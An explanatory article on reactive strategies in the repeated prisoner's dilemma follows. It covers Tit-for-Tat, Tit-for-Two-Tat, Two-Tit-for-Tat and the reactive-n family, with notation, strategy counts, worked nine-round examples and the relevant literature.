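# Reactive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: Tit-for-Tat, Tit-for-Two-Tat, Two-Tit-for-Tat and the memory-n family they belong to

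## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies with limited memory

The prisoner's dilemma is a game between two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested partners that gave it its name. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base the next move on earlier ones, which can make cooperation worthwhile. In a reactive strategy, a player's next move depends only on the co-player's recent moves. The best known is Tit-for-Tat (TFT), which starts with C and then copies the co-player's previous move.

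### The game played once

If both players cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the co-player does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Yet both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, because R exceeds P. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players who took turns defecting could do at least as well as two who cooperated in every round.

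The donation game is the simplest case. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player a benefit b, with b greater than c, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Take b = 3 and c = 1, the values behind every worked example from here on:

| Own move | Co-player's move | Own payoff | In the donation game | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R | b − c | 2 |
| C | D | S | −c | −1 |
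| D | C | T | b | 3 |
| D | D | P | 0 | 0 |

Both conditions hold, because 3 > 2 > 0 > −1 and two rounds of mutual cooperation earn a player 4, while exploiting once and being exploited once earns 2. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, run their simulations with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. This is the same game with one unit added to every payoff, which doesn't change how strategies compare.

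The donation game is distinctive because a player's payoff splits into two separate parts, the benefit from the co-player's move and the cost of the player's own. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) call games with this property "additive" in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. A player's average payoff over many rounds therefore depends only on the two players' overall rates of cooperation, not on which moves coincided. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a player who cooperates in half of all rounds, against a co-player who cooperates in three quarters of them, averages 3 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.75 per round.

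### Many rounds, and how to add them up

In theory, repetition does not produce cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the round before it therefore can't affect the last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give this argument and the usual solution, which is to leave the length of the game open, for instance by giving it a fixed chance of continuing after each round. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton had based their influential biological model, in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), on probabilistic encounters of this sort.

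A game without a fixed end needs a convention for adding up its payoffs. One convention is discounting. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, a payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as a payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead δ² times as much, and so on. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so García and Traulsen multiply the weighted sum by 1 − δ to put it on the scale of a single round. The alternative is to let the game run forever and take the average payoff per round, which is the limit of the sum of the first τ payoffs divided by τ as τ goes to infinity. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024), which extended reactive strategies to longer memories, uses the average.

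The choice between discounted and long-run average payoffs matters most for events that happen early or only once. When TFT plays a player who always defects (ALLD), TFT loses 1 in the first round while ALLD gains 3, and both get 0 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, which gives an expected ten rounds, the normalised payoffs are −0.1 for TFT and 0.3 for ALLD. The long-run averages are both 0, because a single round does not affect an average over infinitely many.

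Using average payoffs also assumes that players are patient. Against TFT, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round. With discounting, that later gain is worth only 3δ, so cooperating with TFT is a best response when δ is at least 1/3, and defecting is better when δ is smaller. More generally, García and Traulsen state that two TFT players have no reason to deviate if δ is large enough. Average payoffs remove this condition, so results based on them are best read as applying to very patient players or very long games.

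The average does not always exist. The preprint *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024), which has the same title as the 2024 paper, describes a player who cooperates once, defects twice, cooperates four times, and keeps doubling the blocks. That player's rate of cooperation swings between about one third and two thirds and never settles. When both players have finite memories, the average always exists, but it can depend on how the game began. Two players who each copy the other's last move earn 2 per round if both open with C, 0 if both open with D, and 1 if they open differently, because they then trade C and D forever. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) keep every cooperation probability a little above 0 and a little below 1, so that the opening moves eventually stop mattering.

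### Strategies and their memory

A strategy for the repeated game specifies the probability of cooperating next after every possible history of play. A pure strategy, such as TFT, uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so past play determines each move. Any other strategy is called random, or stochastic. An example is Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT), which always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in the running example.

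Theorists sort strategies by how many past rounds a player has to remember. Memory-0 strategies, such as ALLD, Always Cooperate (ALLC) and tossing a coin every round, ignore the past. A memory-1 strategy depends only on the previous round and gives a probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. With the outcomes listed in the order both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the player defected, and both defected, TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-Stay Lose-Shift, another much-studied strategy, is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and switches after 0 or −1.

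A memory-n strategy assigns a probability of cooperating to each possible history of the last n rounds. Each player has 2ⁿ possible sequences of n moves, so there are 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ possible histories. Some strategies are not memory-n for any finite n. For example, the player whose blocks double in length needs more than the last n rounds, because however large n is, those rounds can all be cooperative, and the player then cannot tell from them how much of the current block remains.

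### Best replies, equilibria and partners

A best reply to a strategy is one that earns at least as much against it as any other strategy could. The best reply to ALLC is ALLD, which earns 3 in every round. A strategy can have more than one best reply. For example, no strategy can average more than 0 against ALLD, and both ALLD and TFT reach 0. TFT loses only once, and that loss vanishes in the average.

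A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The theory of reactive strategies mostly concerns the symmetric case, in which both players use the same strategy and that strategy is a best reply to itself. If π(σ, p) is the average payoff of strategy σ against p, then p must satisfy π(p, p) ≥ π(σ, p) for every σ. ALLD satisfies this condition because no strategy earns more against a constant defector than defecting does. ALLC fails it because ALLC earns 2 against itself, while ALLD would earn 3 against it. Checking the condition directly would mean testing uncountably many σ, and much of the later theory aims to reduce the number that must be tested.

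A strategy is nice if it is never the first to defect. ALLC and TFT are both nice, and any two nice players cooperate in every round. Niceness alone does not protect a player from exploitation, as ALLC shows. ALLD is a Nash equilibrium, but it leads to constant mutual defection. A partner strategy is both nice and a Nash equilibrium. Glynatsi and her co-workers take the term from earlier work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues; the mathematician Ethan Akin had used the phrase "of Nash type".

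TFT is a partner in the running example. A player who cooperates against it in a fraction x of all rounds loses x per round on average and gains 3x, because TFT returns each cooperative move one round later. The player's average net payoff is therefore 2x, which is at most 2.

### What one round of memory cannot express

Most research on the repeated game has focused on memory-1 strategies, which are few and easy to compute with. But one round of memory is too short even for a simple rule like Tit-for-Two-Tat (TF2T), which defects only if the co-player has defected twice in a row. Suppose the co-player plays C, D, D in the first three rounds. TF2T cooperates in all three, since two defections in a row have not yet occurred when it chooses its moves. In both round two and round three, then, TF2T plays C and the co-player plays D. TF2T must cooperate after round two but defect after round three.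 A memory-1 strategy can't do this, because it has only one probability of cooperating after a round with that outcome.

Strategies can remember more rounds, but the number of probabilities needed to define them grows quickly, from 16 for a memory-2 strategy to 64 for a memory-3 strategy. Glynatsi and colleagues note that most of these longer lists are hard to interpret, although a few, such as Tit-for-Two-Tat, have a simple meaning. They also note that payoffs become laborious to calculate. The calculation involves a 4 × 4 matrix for two memory-1 players and a 16 × 16 matrix for two memory-2 players.

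A reactive strategy depends only on the co-player's moves in the last n rounds and ignores the player's own, which reduces the number of histories it must distinguish from 4ⁿ to 2ⁿ.

| Rounds remembered | Probabilities, both players' moves | Pure strategies | Probabilities, co-player's moves only | Pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 256 |

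Tit-for-Two-Tat is a reactive strategy because it doesn't depend on the player's own past moves. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is not reactive, because its response to a co-player's defection depends on the player's own previous move.

A small family of strategies also lets researchers include every member. García and Traulsen object to models that include only a few hand-picked strategies. In the common trio of ALLC, ALLD and TFT, two of the three are cooperative, and the model overestimates how much cooperation will evolve. Adding every other rule that responds to the co-player's last move changes the result modestly but visibly. García and Traulsen recommend including all strategies of a given complexity. With three rounds of memory, that is feasible for the pure reactive set but not for the full memory-n set.

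### Where the reactive idea came from

Game theorists studied such rules before they had agreed on a name for them. In a 1981 survey, Robert Aumann considered players whose move depends only on the co-player's previous move, and found that, without discounting, the analysis singled out TFT and with it cooperation in every round. He called this case "memory zero", though these are memory-1 strategies in the terms above. This account of his work comes from *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988), which uses "reactive" for any strategy that ignores the player's own past moves, however many of the co-player's past moves it depends on.

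Kalai and colleagues judged pure reactive strategies unfavourably. They discounted future payoffs and required subgame perfection, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because each player's strategy must be a best reply after every possible history, including those with earlier defections. TFT against itself meets this requirement only if the discount rate exactly matches the payoffs, which in the running example means δ = 1/3. For any larger δ, the best reply to TFT is to cooperate from now on, whatever has happened before, but a player using TFT answers a defection with a defection. Kalai and colleagues proved that the only such equilibrium to survive small changes in the discount rate is permanent defection by both players. TFT also fails the stricter test when payoffs are averaged instead of discounted, because after one stray defection two TFT players alternate and earn 1 each, whereas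 returning to C would have earned 2. Partner strategies have to meet only the weaker Nash condition.

Biologists reached the same rules by a different argument. Nowak and Sigmund argued that real animals err and misperceive, so a co-player's last move should only raise or lower their readiness to cooperate. They described a strategy by three numbers: y, the probability of cooperating in the first round; p, the probability after the co-player's C; and q, the probability after the co-player's D. Their working paper of December 1988, published as *Game-dynamical aspects of the prisoner's dilemma* (1989), notes that Tit-for-Two-Tat lies outside this class. Nowak's *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) fully analyzes the pairs (p, q) in the infinitely repeated game and identifies all their Nash equilibria.

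Researchers still use the one-round version. Wolfe and Plotkin call p reciprocity and q forgiveness in their study of populations of learning agents, and Lesigang and colleagues work out the one-round equilibria for additive games with any finite number of moves. In 2024, Nikoleta Glynatsi, Akin, Nowak and Hilbe extended the approach to longer memories in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by replacing the pair (p, q) with one probability for each sequence of the co-player's last n moves. This put Tit-for-Two-Tat in the same family as Tit-for-Tat. They also worked out exactly which members of that family are partners when n is 2 or 3.

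## How a strategy is written as responses to the co-player's last n moves

A reactive-n strategy is a list of 2ⁿ cooperation probabilities, one for each sequence of moves the co-player could have made in the last n rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a sequence an n-history. With one round of memory there are only two histories, C and D, and the list is the pair (p, q) from the older literature. Every extra round doubles the number of histories, and the list has one entry for each:

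- n = 1: C, D
- n = 2: CC, CD, DC, DD
- n = 3: CCC, CCD, CDC, CDD, DCC, DCD, DDC, DDD

The letters list the co-player's moves from oldest to latest, so p(CD) is the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated two rounds ago and defected last round. The entries are in alphabetical order, from all cooperation to all defection.

If a player uses the reactive-2 strategy (1, 0.3, 0.6, 0) and the co-player's first four moves are C, D, D, C, the history after round two is CD, and the player cooperates with probability 0.3. After round three the history is DD, and the player defects for certain. After round four it is DC, and the player cooperates with probability 0.6. Each new move is added on the right and the oldest is dropped from the left, so only two histories can follow any given one. For example, CD can be followed only by DC or DD. Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament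 of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws the three-round version as a network of eight states, each with two incoming and two outgoing links.

The order of the letters is a convention, but it is easy to get wrong. In *The world of strategies with memory*, Kuklin, Porichansky and colleagues (2019) write 1 for C and 0 for D, and put the response to unbroken defection first. They give TFT with two remembered moves as 0011. But their method of shortening lists requires the remembered moves to be read oldest first. In that order, 0011 copies the co-player's move from two rounds ago, and TFT is 0101.

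### The same strategy as a list over both players' moves

Every reactive-n strategy is also a memory-n strategy in which many entries are equal. The memory-1 list has one entry for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, this time with the player's own move first and the co-player's second. A reactive player responds in the same way to CC and DC, because the co-player cooperated in both, and in the same way to CD and DD, because the co-player defected in both. TFT is therefore (1, 0) as a reactive-1 strategy and (1, 0, 1, 0) as a memory-1 strategy, and GTFT changes from (1, 2/3) to (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3). Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) define reactive strategies by these two equalities in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. They also call them "memory-1/2" strategies, since the player uses only half of the last round's outcome.

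With n rounds of memory, each reactive entry appears 2ⁿ times in the memory-n list, once for every sequence of moves the player might have made. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, label the memory-n entries round by round, with the player's own move first in each pair. Their example CCCDDC means that both players cooperated three rounds ago, only the player cooperated two rounds ago, and only the co-player cooperated in the last round. A reactive-3 player responds only to the co-player's moves, the second letter of each pair, and so uses p(CDC). Seven of the other 63 entries share that value.

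### Longer memories contain shorter ones

Any reactive-n strategy is also a reactive-(n + 1) strategy that ignores the oldest move. Because the oldest move is written first in each history, the longer list is the original list written twice, once for histories that begin with C and once for those that begin with D. TFT, for example, is (1, 0) for n = 1, (1, 0, 1, 0) for n = 2 and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for n = 3.

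The same rule, applied in reverse, shows whether a strategy uses all its memory. A reactive-2 strategy needs only the co-player's last move if p(CC) = p(DC) and p(CD) = p(DD). Four of the 16 pure reactive-2 strategies meet this condition, and Kuklin and colleagues list them as 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The other twelve also need the older move. They include TF2T, which is (1, 1, 1, 0), and 2TFT, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) and answers a single defection with two. Of the 256 pure reactive-3 strategies, 16 can be written as reactive-2 strategies, and the other 240 need the oldest of the three moves.

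TFT has the same list as a reactive-2 strategy and as a memory-1 strategy, but the entries refer to different things. The first letter is the co-player's older move in a reactive-2 history and the player's own last move in a memory-1 outcome. Other lists can define different strategies under the two readings. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) is 2TFT as a reactive-2 strategy, but as a memory-1 strategy it is Grim Trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The list (1, 0, 0, 1) is Win-Stay Lose-Shift as a memory-1 strategy, but as a reactive-2 strategy it cooperates whenever the co-player has made the same move twice running, so it cooperates with a constant defector.

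### The family as a cube

For n = 1 the strategies fill a square, with p(C) along one side and p(D) along the other. The corners are the four pure strategies: ALLC at (1, 1), ALLD at (0, 0), TFT at (1, 0), and anti-tit-for-tat at (0, 1), which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference p(C) − p(D) a player's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for TFT, −1 for anti-tit-for-tat, and 0 along the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC, where players cooperate at a fixed rate whatever the co-player does. GTFT has a degree of reciprocity of 1/3 in the running example and is closer to ALLC than to TFT.

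Strategies with two rounds of memory form a four-dimensional cube with 16 corners, and those with three rounds form an eight-dimensional cube with 256. The square of reactive-1 strategies is a flat slice of the four-dimensional cube. Nice strategies all lie on the face where the entry for unbroken cooperation equals 1, which for n = 2 is a three-dimensional cube.

Mistakes keep a strategy's effective cooperation probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Baek and colleagues assume that a player makes the wrong move with a small probability ε, which changes an entry p to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, TFT in effect plays (0.99, 0.01) instead of (1, 0).

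The shape of the cube also matters when strategies are generated at random. Glynatsi and colleagues draw each entry uniformly between 0 and 1, so a strategy with four entries has all of them within 0.05 of 0 or 1 only about once in 10,000 draws. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, argues that the most relevant strategies are near the boundary. In many of his simulations, he sets each entry to its lowest allowed value with probability 1/3 and to its highest with probability 1/3. His memory-1 strategies also have four entries, so about one new strategy in five starts at a corner.

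The mean of a strategy's entries is the player's rate of cooperation against a co-player who tosses a fair coin every round, because all histories are then equally likely. In *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games*, Dilão and Graciano single out the pure strategies that cooperate after exactly half of the histories. Against a coin-tosser, a player using one of these strategies also cooperates half the time, so the two earn the same on average, 1 per round in the running example. There are six of these strategies for n = 2. Dilão and Graciano call them "generalized tit-for-tat", abbreviated GTFT, but they are unrelated to Generous Tit-for-Tat.

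### Counting strategies

A counting strategy depends only on how many of the co-player's last n moves were C. It has n + 1 entries, r(n) down to r(0), where r(i) is the probability of cooperating after i cooperative moves. For n = 2, p(CD) = p(DC) = r(1). For n = 3, p(CCD) = p(CDC) = p(DCC) = r(2), and r(1) is the probability of cooperating after any of the three histories with a single C.

A player using the shorter list must still remember the full sequence of the last n moves. Suppose a player with n = 3 has noted only that the co-player cooperated twice in the last three rounds, and the co-player now cooperates again. If the three moves were DCC, the D drops out and the new count is three. If they were CCD or CDC, a C drops out and the count stays at two. The player needs to know the order of the moves because each one in turn becomes the oldest and drops out. Glynatsi and colleagues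 therefore treat counting strategies as requiring no less memory than other reactive-n strategies.

A counting strategy for one value of n may not be a counting strategy for a larger n. TFT, like every reactive-1 strategy, is a counting strategy for n = 1, but not for n = 2, because it defects after CD and cooperates after DC, although both histories contain one C. The only reactive-1 strategies that remain counting strategies for larger n are those that ignore the co-player.

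Balabanova and colleagues use "counting strategy" differently, to mean a memory-1 strategy that depends on how many of the two players cooperated in the last round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is a counting strategy in their sense because it cooperates if both players did or neither did, but it isn't reactive.

### Self-reactive strategies

A self-reactive-n strategy depends only on the player's own last n moves, not the co-player's, and has one entry for each of the player's own n-histories. In the memory-1 list, a reactive strategy has the pattern (x, y, x, y) and a self-reactive one has the pattern (x, x, y, y). The Alternator defects after its own C and cooperates after its own D, so it is (0, 1) as a self-reactive-1 strategy and (0, 0, 1, 1) in the memory-1 list. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe players who repeat their own move from k rounds ago. With k = 3 and opening moves C, C, D, such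 a player repeats CCD forever.

For each n, there are as many self-reactive strategies as reactive ones, and the two sets share only the strategies that cooperate at a fixed rate. Self-reactive strategies are easy to analyse because the co-player's moves don't affect them. They matter here because one of them is always among the best replies to a reactive strategy.

### Opening moves and the number of strategies

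The list of 2ⁿ entries doesn't specify moves for the first n rounds, because no full history exists yet. Kretz includes these opening moves in the strategy. With three rounds of memory, a pure strategy then needs one choice for round one, two for round two (one for each first move the co-player might have made), four for round three and eight for all later rounds. These 15 choices between C and D give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strategies, compared with 256 when only the eight later-round choices are counted.

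Opening moves matter whenever early rounds count towards the payoff. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) gives each memory-1 strategy an explicit probability of cooperating in the first round of a game with continuation probability δ. A reactive-3 player needs opening moves for the first three rounds, which carry 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the total weight if δ = 0.9.

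When payoffs are averaged over infinitely many rounds, the openings usually don't affect the average. If two players use the same reactive-1 strategy, any difference that the openings make to their chances of cooperating is multiplied by the degree of reciprocity every round. For two GTFT players the degree of reciprocity is 1/3, so less than 1% of the difference is left after five rounds. For two TFT players who each make mistakes with probability 0.01, it is 0.98, and 13% of the difference is left after a hundred rounds. For TFT without mistakes it is 1, so the effect of the openings never fades.

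The opening can determine whether a strategy is an equilibrium. TFT is an equilibrium if it opens with C but not if it opens with D, because either player could raise their average payoff from 0 to 2 by always cooperating. Lesigang and colleagues therefore add a condition on the opening move to their equilibrium theorem for cases where the long-run outcome depends on it. The opening also affects whether a strategy is nice, because a player whose entry for unbroken cooperation is 1 can still defect first by opening with D.

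| n | Pure reactive | Pure counting | Pure reactive, openings included | Pure memory-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 32,768 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 65,536 | 32 | about 2.1 × 10⁹ | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

The formulas for the columns are 2 to the power 2ⁿ, n + 1, 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 and 4ⁿ. Glynatsi and colleagues misprint the number of pure memory-2 strategies as 64,536. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) gives the correct number, 65,536. There are equally many pure reactive-4 strategies because they also respond to four moves, all from the co-player, while memory-2 strategies respond to two moves from each player.

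The difference is even larger when players have more than two possible moves per round. Lesigang and colleagues simulate a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative move. A reactive-1 strategy then has three entries, each a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. By the same arithmetic, this game has 27 pure reactive-1 strategies and 19,683 pure memory-1 strategies.

### Rules outside the family

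A rule is outside the reactive-n family if it ever responds differently to the same n-history of the co-player. *Reactive learning strategies*, which *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) credits to McAvoy and Nowak, let a player respond to its own probability of cooperating in the previous round. They include every memory-1 strategy, so despite their name, many of them are not reactive in the sense used here.

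CAPRI, a memory-3 strategy that Murase and Baek found with a supercomputer search, cannot be written as a response to the co-player's moves alone. When the co-player has cooperated three times in a row, CAPRI cooperates if its own last three moves were CCC or CCD, and defects if they were CDC. It needs a record of both players' moves to distinguish a punishment it should accept from a defection it should punish.

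Win-Stay Lose-Shift cannot be written as a response to the co-player's last move alone because it also responds to its own last move. It changes its move after every defection by the co-player and repeats it after every cooperation. If it opens with C and makes no mistakes, it therefore cooperates exactly when the co-player has defected an even number of times. One extra defection in round one would reverse all its later moves if the co-player's other moves stayed the same, so no finite n is large enough.

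Grim Trigger has the same problem in a simpler form. It cooperates only if the co-player has never defected. A co-player who defects in the first round and then cooperates for n rounds has the same n-history as one who has always cooperated, but Grim Trigger must defect against the first and cooperate with the second. One round of memory is enough if the player can also see its own last move, because a Grim Trigger player who has just defected knows that someone defected earlier. For Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the player's own last move likewise shows whether the number of earlier defections was odd or even. The broader definition of Kalai and colleagues doesn't limit how many of the co-player's moves a strategy may use, so both rules would count as reactive under it as long as the player never makes a mistake.

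A reactive-n strategy can imitate Grim Trigger only for a limited time. The closest one is (1, 0, …, 0), which responds to a defection by defecting until the co-player has cooperated n times in a row. With n = 1 this is TFT, and with n = 2 it is 2TFT.

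## Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, Tit-for-Two-Tat and Two-Tit-for-Tat as members of the family

Six familiar strategies are corners of the four-dimensional cube of reactive-2 strategies. The middle columns of the table show how each responds to the co-player's last two moves, with the older move listed first.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
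| TF2T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Defect only if the co-player defected in both of the last two rounds |
| Delayed TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Copy the co-player's move from two rounds ago |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the co-player's last move |
| 2TFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect if the co-player defected in either of the last two rounds |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defect |

Delayed TFT is the least known of the six. Glynatsi and colleagues define a version for every delay k, in which the player copies the opponent's move from k rounds ago. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (2025) calls the k = 2 version "2-step copy".

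Under TFT's four entries, in order, a player cooperates after two cooperative moves by the co-player, defects if the co-player has just started defecting, cooperates if the co-player has just stopped, and defects after two defections. TF2T changes only the second entry, so a player keeps cooperating until the co-player defects twice in a row. 2TFT changes only the third, so a player who sees the co-player stop defecting waits for a second cooperative move before cooperating. Delayed TFT changes both entries and responds to either change one round late.

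These four strategies all cooperate after CC and defect after DD. Their responses to a co-player who has just changed course cover every possible combination:

| | Cooperate after DC | Defect after DC |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect after CD** | TFT | 2TFT |
| **Cooperate after CD** | TF2T | Delayed TFT |

### The other ten corners

Most of the remaining pure reactive-2 strategies have no common name.

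| List | When the player cooperates |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | Always, unless the co-player has just started defecting |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Always, unless the co-player has just stopped defecting |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | When the co-player's last two moves were the same |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | When the co-player's last two moves were different |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | Always, unless the co-player has cooperated twice in a row |
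| (0, 1, 0, 1) | When the co-player defected last round (anti-tit-for-tat) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | When the co-player defected two rounds ago |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | Only when the co-player has just started defecting |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Only when the co-player has just stopped defecting |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Only when the co-player has defected twice in a row |

Three of these lists begin with 1, so a player using them can be nice. But all three also end with 1, so a constant defector eventually earns 3 in every round against them. Of the three, (1, 0, 1, 1) has the clearest rationale. It answers the start of a run of defections with a single defection and then tries to restore cooperation, even if the co-player keeps defecting. The list (1, 1, 0, 1) is harder to justify, because it punishes co-players who have just stopped defecting but not those who continue.

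The seven lists that begin with 0 are strategies that defect against a steady cooperator. Some, such as anti-tit-for-tat and its delayed version, (0, 0, 1, 1), reward defection outright. The last, (0, 0, 0, 1), has a published counterpart with three rounds of memory, Fortress-3, which cooperates only after three defections in a row. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) gives a table for Fortress-3.

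### Nine rounds against the same co-player

Suppose the co-player's moves are C, C, D, C, D, D, C, C, C. In the first two rounds, a player can act as if the co-player had cooperated in the two rounds before the game began. This gives the usual cooperative openings. It also means that 2TFT would defect in round two if the co-player defected in round one, without waiting for a full two-round history.

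| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player's move | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| History before the round | CC | CC | CC | CD | DC | CD | DD | DC | CC |
| TFT | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C |
| TF2T | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| 2TFT | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C |
| Delayed TFT | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | C |

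TFT defects in rounds 4, 6 and 7, one round after each defection by the co-player. TF2T does not respond to the isolated defection in round 3 and defects only in round 7, after the defections in rounds 5 and 6. 2TFT defects in every round from 4 to 8. It requires two consecutive cooperative moves before it cooperates again, and the co-player cooperates in round 4 but defects in round 5. Delayed TFT defects as often as TFT, but one round later each time.

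TFT answers a run of L defections with L defections of its own, 2TFT with L + 1, and TF2T with L − 1. The co-player here has one run of length one and another of length two, so in total TFT defects 1 + 2 = 3 times, 2TFT 2 + 3 = 5 times, and TF2T 0 + 1 = 1 time.

### Mirror images

TF2T defects only if the co-player has defected twice in a row. 2TFT is the same rule with defection and cooperation swapped, so it cooperates only if the co-player has cooperated twice in a row.

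The same swap of C and D turns TF2T's list into 2TFT's. Swapping them in the histories turns CC into DD and CD into DC, which reverses the order of the entries. Swapping them in the responses turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. TF2T's list, (1, 1, 1, 0), first becomes (0, 1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 0, 0), 2TFT's list.

TFT, delayed TFT, anti-tit-for-tat and delayed anti-tit-for-tat are each their own mirror image. These are the four strategies that copy or reverse a single earlier move. The other twelve corners form six mirror-image pairs, one of which is ALLC and ALLD.

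The swap also applies to opening moves, so the exact mirror image of a TF2T player who opens with C is a 2TFT player who opens with D and is therefore not nice. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), two participants described almost exactly this pair of rules when asked how they had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was labelled "A" and defection "B". One participant reported starting with A and always choosing it unless the other person played B twice in a row. The other, who played a version with a smaller benefit from cooperation, reported choosing B every time unless the other person had played A for two rounds in a row.

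The symmetry applies to the responses but not to the payoffs, since mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection. This is why 2TFT can be a partner strategy in the running example while TF2T is not. Against a co-player who tosses a coin each round, TF2T cooperates in three quarters of rounds and earns 3 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 per round, while 2TFT cooperates in one quarter and earns 1.25. The coin-tosser averages 1.75 against TF2T and 0.25 against 2TFT.

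TF2T and 2TFT are both counting strategies, because they give the same response to CD and DC. Their probabilities of cooperating after the co-player has cooperated in two, one or none of the last two rounds are (1, 1, 0) for TF2T and (1, 0, 0) for 2TFT. With ALLC and ALLD at the ends, they form a scale of strictness. ALLC cooperates after any number of recent defections, TF2T after at most one in the last two rounds, 2TFT only after none, and ALLD never cooperates. TFT is not on this scale because it isn't a counting strategy when treated as a reactive-2 strategy.

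### More than two rounds

Both rules extend to any number of rounds. Tit-for-n-Tat (TFnT) defects only after n defections in a row, so every entry in its list is 1 except the last. n-Tit-for-Tat (nTFT) defects if any of the co-player's last n moves was D, so every entry is 0 except the first. With three rounds of memory, the lists are:

- TF3T: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
- 3TFT: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

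For every n, TFnT and nTFT are counting strategies and mirror images of each other, and when n = 1 both are TFT. As n grows, TFnT becomes more like ALLC and nTFT more like Grim Trigger. Against an opponent that cooperates at random half the time, TFnT cooperates in a fraction 1 − 1/2ⁿ of rounds and nTFT in a fraction 1/2ⁿ, which is 7/8 and 1/8 for n = 3.

A strategy can also wait longer before punishing and punish for longer. Fudenberg and colleagues include a rule they call "2-Tits-for-2-Tats" (2TF2T), which answers two defections in a row with two rounds of defection. The player defects if the co-player's last three moves include two consecutive defections. That is true of CDD, DDC and DDD, so the reactive-3 list is:

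| CCC | CCD | CDC | CDD | DCC | DCD | DDC | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

2TF2T needs more than two rounds of memory. Its second round of punishment follows DDC, but it cooperates after CDC, and a player who remembered only the last two rounds would see DC in both cases. 2TF2T is also not a counting strategy, because it cooperates after DCD but defects after CDD and DDC, although all three contain two defections. Against the co-player in the nine-round example, it defects in rounds 7 and 8.

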